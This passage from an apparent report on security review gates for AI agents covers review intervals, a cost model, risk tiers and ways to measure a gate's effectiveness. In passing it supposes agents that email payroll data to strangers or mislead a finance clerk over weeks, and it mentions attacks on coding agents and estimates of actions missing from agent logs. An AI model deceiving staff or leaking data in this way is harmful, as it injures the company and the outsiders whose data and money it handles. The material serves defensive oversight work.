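The EU code's provisions give no data or calculation to support an interval of either 12 months or six. Both look like conventions chosen to fit how companies plan and report. There is better support for the events that prompt a review. The UK institute's incident followed the arrival of more capable models, and several of the attacks on coding agents depended on a particular setting. But nobody seems to have measured how quickly the threat models of real agents go out of date, so any interval is partly a guess.

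### How far capability moves between reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's capability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

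At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) in T months, which is 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six and about 10 in a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks with checkable answers, which is more than three working days. If the trend continued for a year, the figure would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A threat model that assumes an agent will give up when a task gets difficult could be badly out of date within a year.

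Attackers can use newer models against a company even if its own agent stays on the same model and becomes no more capable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, that new cyber capabilities abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The Five Eyes intelligence partners have also warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*.

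METR's 3.6-month doubling trend is strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so it does not show that an agent's security risk doubles at the same rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the evaluations models designed for METR's researchers were useful to them, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not be general.

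It is fairly easy to check whether an agent has broken into software, because an attack either works or fails. The risk of such attacks may therefore follow METR's trend quite closely. Misleading a finance clerk over several weeks takes a different sort of ability, and a time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of whether an agent has it.

Permissions also keep risk from rising in step with capability. A properly enforced list of approved addresses still restricts a model with ten times the horizon. If the software has a flaw that only a strong model can find, the risk may stay near zero through several doublings of the horizon and then jump. Newer models can also behave better, as Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's simulated exercise.

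So METR's figure is a good reason to distrust a two-year-old threat model and to review the threat model when there is a new AI model, but it isn't enough to determine how often to schedule reviews.

### Calculating an interval from costs

A better starting point is to compare the cost of reviewing with the cost of leaving flaws in place. The calculation needs four quantities:

- c, the cost of one review
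- λ, the number of new flaws that arise each month
- h, the average monthly cost of a flaw while nobody has found it
- r, the review's recall for flaws

If the company reviews the agent every T months, reviews cost c/T a month. A new flaw arises, on average, halfway between two reviews, so it waits T/2 months for the next one. If that review misses it, it waits another T months. When every review has the same independent chance r of finding the flaw, it takes 1/r reviews on average, which means 1/r − 1 extra waits. The flaw's average lifetime is therefore:

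T/2 + T(1/r − 1) = T(1/r − 1/2)

Multiplying this lifetime by the number of new flaws a month and by the monthly cost of each gives the cost of undiscovered flaws. The total monthly cost is then:

c/T + λhT(1/r − 1/2)

Frequent reviews make the first term large, and rare reviews make the second term large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(c / (λh(1/r − 1/2)))

Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewing an agent costs $20,000, one new flaw appears every two months (λ = 0.5), and each undiscovered flaw costs $10,000 a month. With perfect reviews (r = 1), the best interval is √(20,000 / 2,500) = 2.8 months. With r = 0.36, the average recall of the student teams that used STRIDE on ordinary software, it falls to 1.3 months. The students' recall was for threats rather than flaws, so it is only a stand-in for r.

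| Interval between reviews | Monthly cost if r = 1 | Monthly cost if r = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $22,500 | $31,400 |
| 3 months | $14,200 | $40,800 |
| 6 months | $18,300 | $71,700 |
| 12 months | $31,700 | $138,300 |

If reviews are perfect, any interval from about two to four months works about equally well. Reviewing annually costs more than twice as much in total as reviewing quarterly, even though the company pays for only a quarter as many reviews.

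The 1.3-month result assumes that every review has the same 36% chance of finding a flaw, even one that five earlier reviews missed. That is probably false. If the payroll connection isn't on the diagram, reviewers who start from that diagram will miss it every time. Adamov and colleagues' AI tool also tended to miss again what it had missed before.

At the opposite extreme, reviewers find 36% of flaws at the first opportunity and never find the rest. Extra reviews can then shorten the life of only the findable flaws, which arise at 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 a month. For these, r is 1, so the best interval is √(20,000 / (0.18 × 10,000 × 0.5)) = 4.7 months. A recall of 36%, which seemed to justify reviews every six weeks, therefore justifies less frequent reviews here than a perfect reviewer would need.

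The other flaws accumulate at 0.32 a month. After a year there would be nearly four, together costing about $38,000 a month, and changing the review schedule would not help. The company would do better to spend the money on a different kind of search, such as an outside tester, a reviewer who draws a new diagram, or a comparison of the diagram with the live permissions. Real reviews probably fall between these extremes.

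The formula also uses a steady rate of new flaws, although many arrive with a new tool or model. If reviews before each change stopped three-quarters of new flaws, λ would fall to a quarter of its value and the best calendar interval would double, from 2.8 to 5.7 months. This is the main economic argument for combining event reviews with calendar reviews. The cost h is also an average, so it doesn't show how severe a rare loss could be. A 1% monthly chance of losing $1 million averages $10,000 a month, but a small company might not survive the loss, so it should use a shorter interval than the formula gives.

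Because the formula takes a square root, an error in an estimate causes a proportionally smaller error in the review interval. If an undiscovered flaw really costs four times the estimate, the best interval is half as long as the calculated one. A company with only rough estimates can still tell whether an agent needs reviews every few months or every few years.

### A worked proposal for three levels of risk

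The schedule below is a proposal for the low, middle and high risk tiers described earlier, not an existing standard. The costs and flaw rates are invented. The calendar intervals are calculated from the formula with r = 1, then rounded for convenience. For the high-risk agent, three months also falls between 1.3 and 4.7 months, the intervals calculated under the two assumptions about missed flaws.

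| | Low risk (Tier 1) | Middle risk (Tier 2) | High risk (Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Staff handbook chatbot | Office assistant without payroll access | Agent that approves supplier payments |
| **Cost of a full review** | $1,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| **New flaws a month** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Monthly cost of each flaw** | $150 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| **Interval from the formula** | 11.5 months | 6.0 months | 2.8 months |
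| **Full review at least every** | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| **Before a planned change to the model, tools, permissions, data or users** | Short checklist | Review of the change and every data path it affects | The same, plus new attack tests |
| **After a serious incident or an unexplained change** | Review within 30 days | Restrict access within a day; review within two weeks | Restrict access at once; review before restoring it |
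| **Automatic check of permissions, versions and test results** | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |

A planned change that would move an agent into a higher tier should get that tier's full review before it goes live. For example, a checklist isn't enough if someone wants to give the handbook chatbot access to health records.

The review of a planned change can be short because it starts from an approved threat model. The periodic review should start from the live system instead, with a fresh permissions export and a new diagram. Otherwise it will repeat old omissions, and it may miss a danger created by several changes that each looked harmless. At the high-risk tier, someone who didn't carry out the previous review should lead every second periodic review.

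Expiring credentials can enforce the review dates, as they can for exceptions. If the review is late, the payment agent should go back to recommending payments for a person to approve, so that suppliers still get paid.

A company with 30 high-risk agents would need 120 full reviews a year under this schedule, at a cost of $2.4 million. If it can't staff them, it should remove permissions from some agents until they qualify for a lower tier. Removing an agent's permission to approve payments without a person would halve the number of reviews it needs, provided nothing else keeps it in the high-risk tier.

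## How to measure a gate's cost and effectiveness

A company that spends $2.4 million a year on reviews should count the serious flaws that the gate prevented and that testing and other controls would have let through. A serious flaw here means one that could cause a large loss or harm people outside the company. The company should then compare that number with the staff time, delays and abandoned releases that result from the gate.

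Abandoned releases are easy to miss, because a team that expects a long review may drop an idea without telling anyone. Dropping a harmless agent loses whatever it would have earned, but dropping one that would have emailed payroll data to strangers is a benefit of the gate.

The overlap between controls can vary sharply by type of flaw. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells a code scanner, compared AI agents with that scanner. Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the SQL injection flaws that the scanner reported, but only 8% of the resource-limit flaws and none of the cross-site request forgery flaws, which let a hostile web page send requests in a user's name. The benchmark used the scanner's findings as the answer key, so it can't show which tool is better. But a company that assumes testing catches half of every type of flaw could be badly wrong about some of them,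 including the type it most wants to prevent.

Lipner and Howard point out that bug counts understate the value of threat modelling, because much of its benefit comes from preventing people from creating bugs. If a team removes the office assistant's access to the payroll folder while drawing the diagram, the reviewer will never see a flaw there. The company can ask teams to log such changes with the original design, and count those that a reviewer agrees prevented a serious flaw. This relies on judgement, and teams will be tempted to claim too many.

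### Measures that can be gamed

Companies often report something easier to count, such as threats logged or reviews completed. Adamov and colleagues note that the number of valid threats to a system has no theoretical upper limit, so a team can keep adding to its list without finding another flaw. Reviewers can raise the count of completed reviews fastest by approving everything.

Teams also learn which answers reviewers accept without further questions. If reviewers once accepted "an employee approves each action" as a countermeasure, teams will reuse the phrase in later threat models, including those for agents whose users approve 200 actions a day without reading them. A simple check is to remove the agent's name from a threat model and ask a reviewer which of three agents it describes. If the reviewer can't tell, the team probably copied the threat model.

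Making the form longer may not help. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 people reviewed a code change that contained two vulnerabilities. Those told to focus on security were at least eight times more likely to detect vulnerabilities, but adding a security checklist brought no further improvement. The study covered code review of ordinary software, and a checklist might do more for threat modelling, where many people still need a reminder about prompt injection. Even then, a completed checklist is weak evidence that anybody looked harder.

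| Measure | How people can improve it without improving security | What to measure as well |
|---|---|---|
| Threats logged | Split one threat into five | Serious flaws that someone outside the team confirmed |
| Reviews completed | Approve copied threat models | Share of planted flaws that reviewers found |
| Findings closed | Accept the risk instead of repairing the flaw | Repairs that passed a new test |
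| High-severity threats still open | Rate them as Moderate | Ratings by people who don't know the launch date |
| Days from submission to decision | Return the submission as incomplete and restart the clock | Days from the first request to release |
| Escaped flaws | Stop looking for them | Escaped flaws found per day of searching |

### Planting known flaws

A company can measure its reviewers' recall, the share of flaws they find, by planting flaws in an agent's design documents. Someone outside the review makes the changes, for instance by giving the office assistant a credential that never expires, and keeps a sealed record of them. If the reviewers find six of ten planted flaws, their measured recall is 60%. With such a small sample, their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. If they found 24 of 40, the range would narrow to about 45% to 74%.

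The result applies only to flaws like the planted ones. People plant flaws they can imagine, and reviewers with similar training can probably imagine them too, so measured recall is likely too high.

The number of flaws in each design also matters. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave language models files containing one to nine vulnerabilities. In C code, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% when each file had one, but only 46% when each had nine. Newer models may not stop searching so early, but planting one flaw in each of many designs is still safer than planting nine in one. Some designs should contain none, or reviewers will learn to search until they find the planted flaw and then stop.

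Planted false threats can test whether reviewers block releases for no reason. In the experiment described earlier, from *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024), half the threats on each list are bogus. One is that an outsider with no privileges could submit code to a GitHub repository, which the repository's protection rules would prevent. Mbaka and Tuma also observe that there is no agreed definition of when a threat analysis is done. A required score on planted flaws could be a rough substitute.

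Planted flaws belong only in documents or a test copy, and whoever plants one has to remove it before the release.

### Two independent reviews

Capture–recapture can use two reviews by people who don't confer to estimate how many real flaws remain, which planting flaws doesn't reveal. The method comes from ecology, where researchers mark and release the animals they catch, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

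Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that this person finds about half of all flaws. If 10 is half, there are about 20 in total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain unseen. Chapman's estimate, which corrects for small numbers, gives (13 × 11 / 7) − 1 = 19.4 flaws in total. The approximate 95% interval runs from the 16 flaws already found to about 25, so zero to about nine may remain unseen.

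Eick and colleagues were the first to use the method on software inspections, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the same formula to links in a computer-checked proof. They tried it on 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but couldn't check the estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later checked the method's estimates on four documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. The two-reviewer version is therefore only a rough check.

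The estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the agent has ten more flaws, all involving access that is missing from the diagram both reviewers used. Neither can find them, so their lists don't change and the estimate stays at 20, although the true number is 30. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences in how hard flaws are to find and how skilled the searchers are. These versions help with flaws that are hard to find, but not with flaws that no reviewer could have found.

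When logs don't lose records independently, an estimate of the missing actions can be wrong with nothing in the result to show it. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from an AI agent's logs. When simulated logs lost records independently, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When losses were a fifth more common among actions that one of the logs couldn't show, the interval was barely wider but contained the true number only 19% of the time.

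Giving the reviewers different material reduces the problem, but it can make the estimate too high. If one reads only the diagram and the other only the exported permissions, they might find just two flaws in common, and the formula would give 12 × 10 / 2 = 60. Someone also has to decide which entries describe the same flaw, and each mistaken match lowers the estimate.

### Counting escaped flaws

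Escaped flaws, meaning those found after release, are the most direct evidence of a gate's failures. Raw counts are misleading because an agent with thousands of users will produce more reports than one that five people tried for a month. A company should count escaped flaws per month of use and search for them equally hard in every agent. For example, it could give an outside tester two days with each agent three months after release.

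Counting reported vulnerabilities may make more careful teams look worse. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that software packages with more good security practices also had more reported vulnerabilities. The practices probably didn't cause the vulnerabilities. A popular package may attract both better maintenance and more people looking for flaws, and the researchers call for better control of such factors.

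Serious escaped flaws are also rare, which makes a change in their number hard to interpret. A company that averages six a year would have three or fewer in about 15% of years by chance, so the number could halve after it introduced a gate that had no effect.

### Microsoft's before-and-after counts

The best-known figures for a programme that includes a gate come from ordinary software. Microsoft developed Windows 2000 without its Security Development Lifecycle, and the next version, Windows Server 2003, with most of it in place. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives the number of security bulletins for each, and Microsoft (2005) reported the fall in critical or important vulnerabilities.

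| Comparison | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bulletins, Windows 2000 and Server 2003 (eWeek) | 62 | 24 | −61% |
| Critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year, same products (Microsoft) | Not stated | Not stated | −63% |
| Vulnerabilities in the first two and a half years, previous version and Server 2003 (Microsoft) | 84 | 49 | −42% |
| Vulnerabilities in Windows XP SP2 and Vista, an early projection (Microsoft) | Not stated | Not stated | About −50% |

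One bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, so the rows don't measure the same thing. The fall over two and a half years might be smaller because the advantage shrank as people studied the new product for longer, or only because the count included less severe vulnerabilities.

These reductions are large, but it is unclear how much threat modelling contributed, because Microsoft introduced it together with training, code review, scanning tools, security testing and the Final Security Review. That review also changed Windows Server 2003's default settings, and a safer default can make a flaw harmless without anyone finding it. Bulletins for all Microsoft products fell too, from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004, according to eWeek, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, although the new practices were also spreading to other products in those years.

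Lipner and Howard called it premature to claim conclusively that the lifecycle made Microsoft's software more secure. They report that Microsoft's central security team considered threat modelling the most important component of the lifecycle, but they describe the evidence for this as anecdotal. The team was also judging its own programme.

A stronger before-and-after study estimates what would have happened without the change. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* (Fischer, Höbenreich and Grossklags, 2023) did this for about 51,000 software projects. Alerts about components with known vulnerabilities increased the number of security updates by about 149% over the number predicted without them. Code scanning reduced one common type of JavaScript vulnerability by only 2%. Counting the features launched would not have shown this difference in effect.

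Such a prediction can still be wrong if something else changes at the same time as the intervention. Fischer and colleagues say that only GitHub could have run a randomised experiment, because it controlled who got the features. A company introducing its own gate has the same control, so it could run one.

### Comparing teams

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of a security release gate for AI agents or ordinary software. *A Security Practices Evaluation Framework*, a guide to measuring security practices, describes the published evidence for their effectiveness as limited.

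Thompson's 2017 dissertation on open-source projects, *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, is the closest thing to a controlled evaluation. Thompson compared 144 projects where the share of changes reviewed had suddenly risen with 1,576 where review stayed uncommon.

The effect depended on how many security issues a project had in the earlier period. For a project with 50, Thompson's model predicts 21 in the later period if the project began reviewing between half and three-quarters of its changes, and about 34 if it didn't. For a project that started with none, it predicts 12 if the project began reviewing that much and about six if it didn't. More review may lead to more reports, so the second result doesn't necessarily mean that the software got worse. The 42 projects that reviewed even more of their changes had no significant improvement in security,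 though the estimates for so few projects were imprecise.

These projects chose when to start code review, so a new maintainer might have introduced it while improving security in other ways. Code review also examines individual changes, whereas a threat model covers the design.

A company can avoid self-selection by introducing its gate to teams in random order. Suppose eight teams build agents. The company draws lots, and two teams start using the gate in April, two in June, two in August and two in October. From April through September, it can compare teams that have started with teams that are still waiting. A new AI model or a wave of attacks would affect both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison much. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Google randomly assigned its own engineers to two groups to study how AI tools affect speed,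 which shows that a large company can run a trial on its own staff.

Staggered rollout designs usually assume that a team keeps using the gate once it has started, as *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) does. The gate will look less effective than it is if a team quietly goes back to releasing agents without review, or if waiting teams copy the others' threat models. It will look more effective than it is if waiting teams rush out risky agents before their start date.

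Eight teams are too few to measure a change in rare incidents, but enough to roughly estimate delay, since every release has a date. The company should put high-risk agents through the gate from the first day and use the random order only for medium-risk agents.

### Comparing agents near the threshold

If the gate is already running, a company can compare agents just above and just below the score that triggers a full review. Suppose the trigger is a risk score of 60 out of 100. Agents that score 58 and 62 are probably similar, but only those that score 62 get the review. If escaped flaws drop abruptly at 60, the review is a likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots* applied it to 1,466 GitHub projects, using the adoption of a review bot as the cut-off.

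The comparison fails if teams adjust their answers to score 59, which would leave a suspicious cluster of agents just below the line. It also fails if other safeguards start at the same score. In the tiers proposed earlier, an agent that enters Tier 3 gets red teaming and a shutdown test as well as a stricter review, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of all three. A company with 40 agents a year may have only five or six near the line, too few to learn anything about escaped flaws.

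The threshold also affects how many changes a gate delays. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes how Meta scored changes to ordinary software by their risk of causing a severe fault for users. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of those faults, the riskiest 10% would have caught 27.9%, and the riskiest half would have caught 84.6%. Extending the gate from the riskiest half to all changes would double the number held but catch only about 15% more of the faults.

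Some companies have frozen deployments during important periods, blocking every change. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that only about 5% of changes at Prime Video have historically caused incidents, so its freezes delay about 19 harmless changes for each harmful one. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that moved away from such freezes to balance risk against developer productivity.

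All these figures are about faults and outages. "Caught" means only that the gate would have held the change, and a reviewer would still have had to find the problem.

### What one prevented flaw costs

In this example, a company releases 40 agents a year, each with three serious flaws when it reaches the gate. A review costs $17,500, made up of $7,500 in staff time and $10,000 for a week's delay. Reviewers find 36% of the flaws, and teams fix 80% of those. The 36% is again the stand-in recall taken from Scandariato and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

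| | Other controls catch half of what the review finds | Other controls catch 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws in 40 agents | 120 | 120 |
| Found by the review (36%) | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Not caught by anything else | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| Fixed (80%) | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| Cost of 40 reviews | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| **Cost per extra flaw prevented** | **about $40,500** | **about $101,000** |

If the company divided the cost by all 43 flaws in the review reports, it would get about $16,000 per flaw and think the gate is far cheaper than it is.

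The number of agents cancels out, which leaves a short formula:

cost per extra flaw = c / (f × r × (1 − o) × x)

Here c is the cost of a review, f the number of serious flaws per agent, r the recall, o the share of the found flaws that other controls would have caught, and x the share that teams fix. In the first column, the cost per flaw is 17,500 / (3 × 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.8). Doubling the recall would halve the cost per flaw. Better testing raises the cost per flaw because it leaves fewer flaws that only the review would catch.

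The total cost can also include the value of abandoned releases. If the gate caused teams to drop two harmless agents worth $100,000 each, the total would rise to $900,000 and the cost per flaw to about $52,000.

Whether $40,500 is a good price depends on how much harm each flaw would have done. In the review schedule proposed earlier, an undiscovered flaw cost $10,000 a month in a high-risk agent, $1,500 in a middle-risk agent and $150 in the staff handbook chatbot. At those rates, the $17,500 review pays for itself if the flaw would otherwise have lasted at least four months in the high-risk agent, 27 months in the middle-risk agent, or more than 22 years in the chatbot. If other controls catch 80%, the high-risk figure rises to ten months. The review is therefore probably worth the money for an agent that approves payments, but not for the chatbot.

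### An evaluation that fits into a year

Suppose the company's 40 agents consist of 16 in Tier 3 and 24 in Tier 2, and that eight teams build the Tier 2 agents. Before it starts, the company should write down what counts as a serious flaw, which measures it will use and what results would make it drop the gate. It could then proceed as follows:

1. **January to March:** record staff hours, days from first request to release, abandoned agents, and the serious flaws that existing tests find. *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (2026), a plan for evaluating changes to software delivery, uses a similar baseline of 8 to 12 weeks. Tier 3 agents go through the gate from the first day.
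2. **April to October:** two of the eight teams join every two months, in random order.
3. **At every gated release:** reviewers and testers work separately and don't see each other's findings until both have finished. Three people who don't know who found which flaw then decide whether it is real and serious, and whether an existing limit would have made it harmless.
4. **In half the reviews:** someone plants one known flaw. Eight agents also get a second independent review, for a capture–recapture estimate.
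5. **Three months after each release:** an outside tester spends two days with the agent, whether or not it went through the gate. For agents released in the autumn, this check falls in the following year.

In the third step, the testers work without seeing the threat model so that the company can measure the overlap, the most uncertain number in the cost formula. This is slightly artificial, because testers would normally use the threat model to decide where to look. But without a gate they might not have one, so their separate results are the right comparison. Once the company has recorded both lists, the testers should read the threat model and test again before the release.

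The gate would cover all 16 Tier 3 agents and, because teams join gradually, about half of the 24 in Tier 2. At the rates in the cost example, reviews of those 28 agents would find about 30 serious flaws. If nothing else would have caught 15 of them, the true share of flaws that only the gate would catch could be from about 33% to 67%. That range alone puts the cost of finding each such flaw between roughly $30,000 and $61,000, and uncertainty about the other numbers would widen it. One year is enough to distinguish a good gate from a useless one, but too short to detect a slight improvement.

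The company then applies a rule to each tier. The limits below assume that it would pay up to $60,000 to prevent one serious flaw.

| Cost per extra flaw | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below $60,000 | Keep the gate |
| $60,000 to $120,000, or reviewers found under a third of the planted flaws | Change it, and measure for six more months |
| Above $120,000 | Replace the full review with a short checklist and a comparison of permissions |

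The right change depends on which measurement is poor. If recall is low, reviewers could start from the live permissions instead of the team's diagram. If other controls catch most of the same flaws, the review could concentrate on the types of flaw that testers miss. If teams don't fix the flaws that reviewers find, the gate needs more power to block releases, and if delay is the main problem, it needs more reviewers.

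The rule needs an exception for Tier 3, because an average can hide a rare disaster. If the review prevented even one flaw that could have caused irreversible harm to outsiders, the company should keep the gate for that tier for another year, whatever the average cost. The internal audit department should make the decision, since the security team would be judging its own work.
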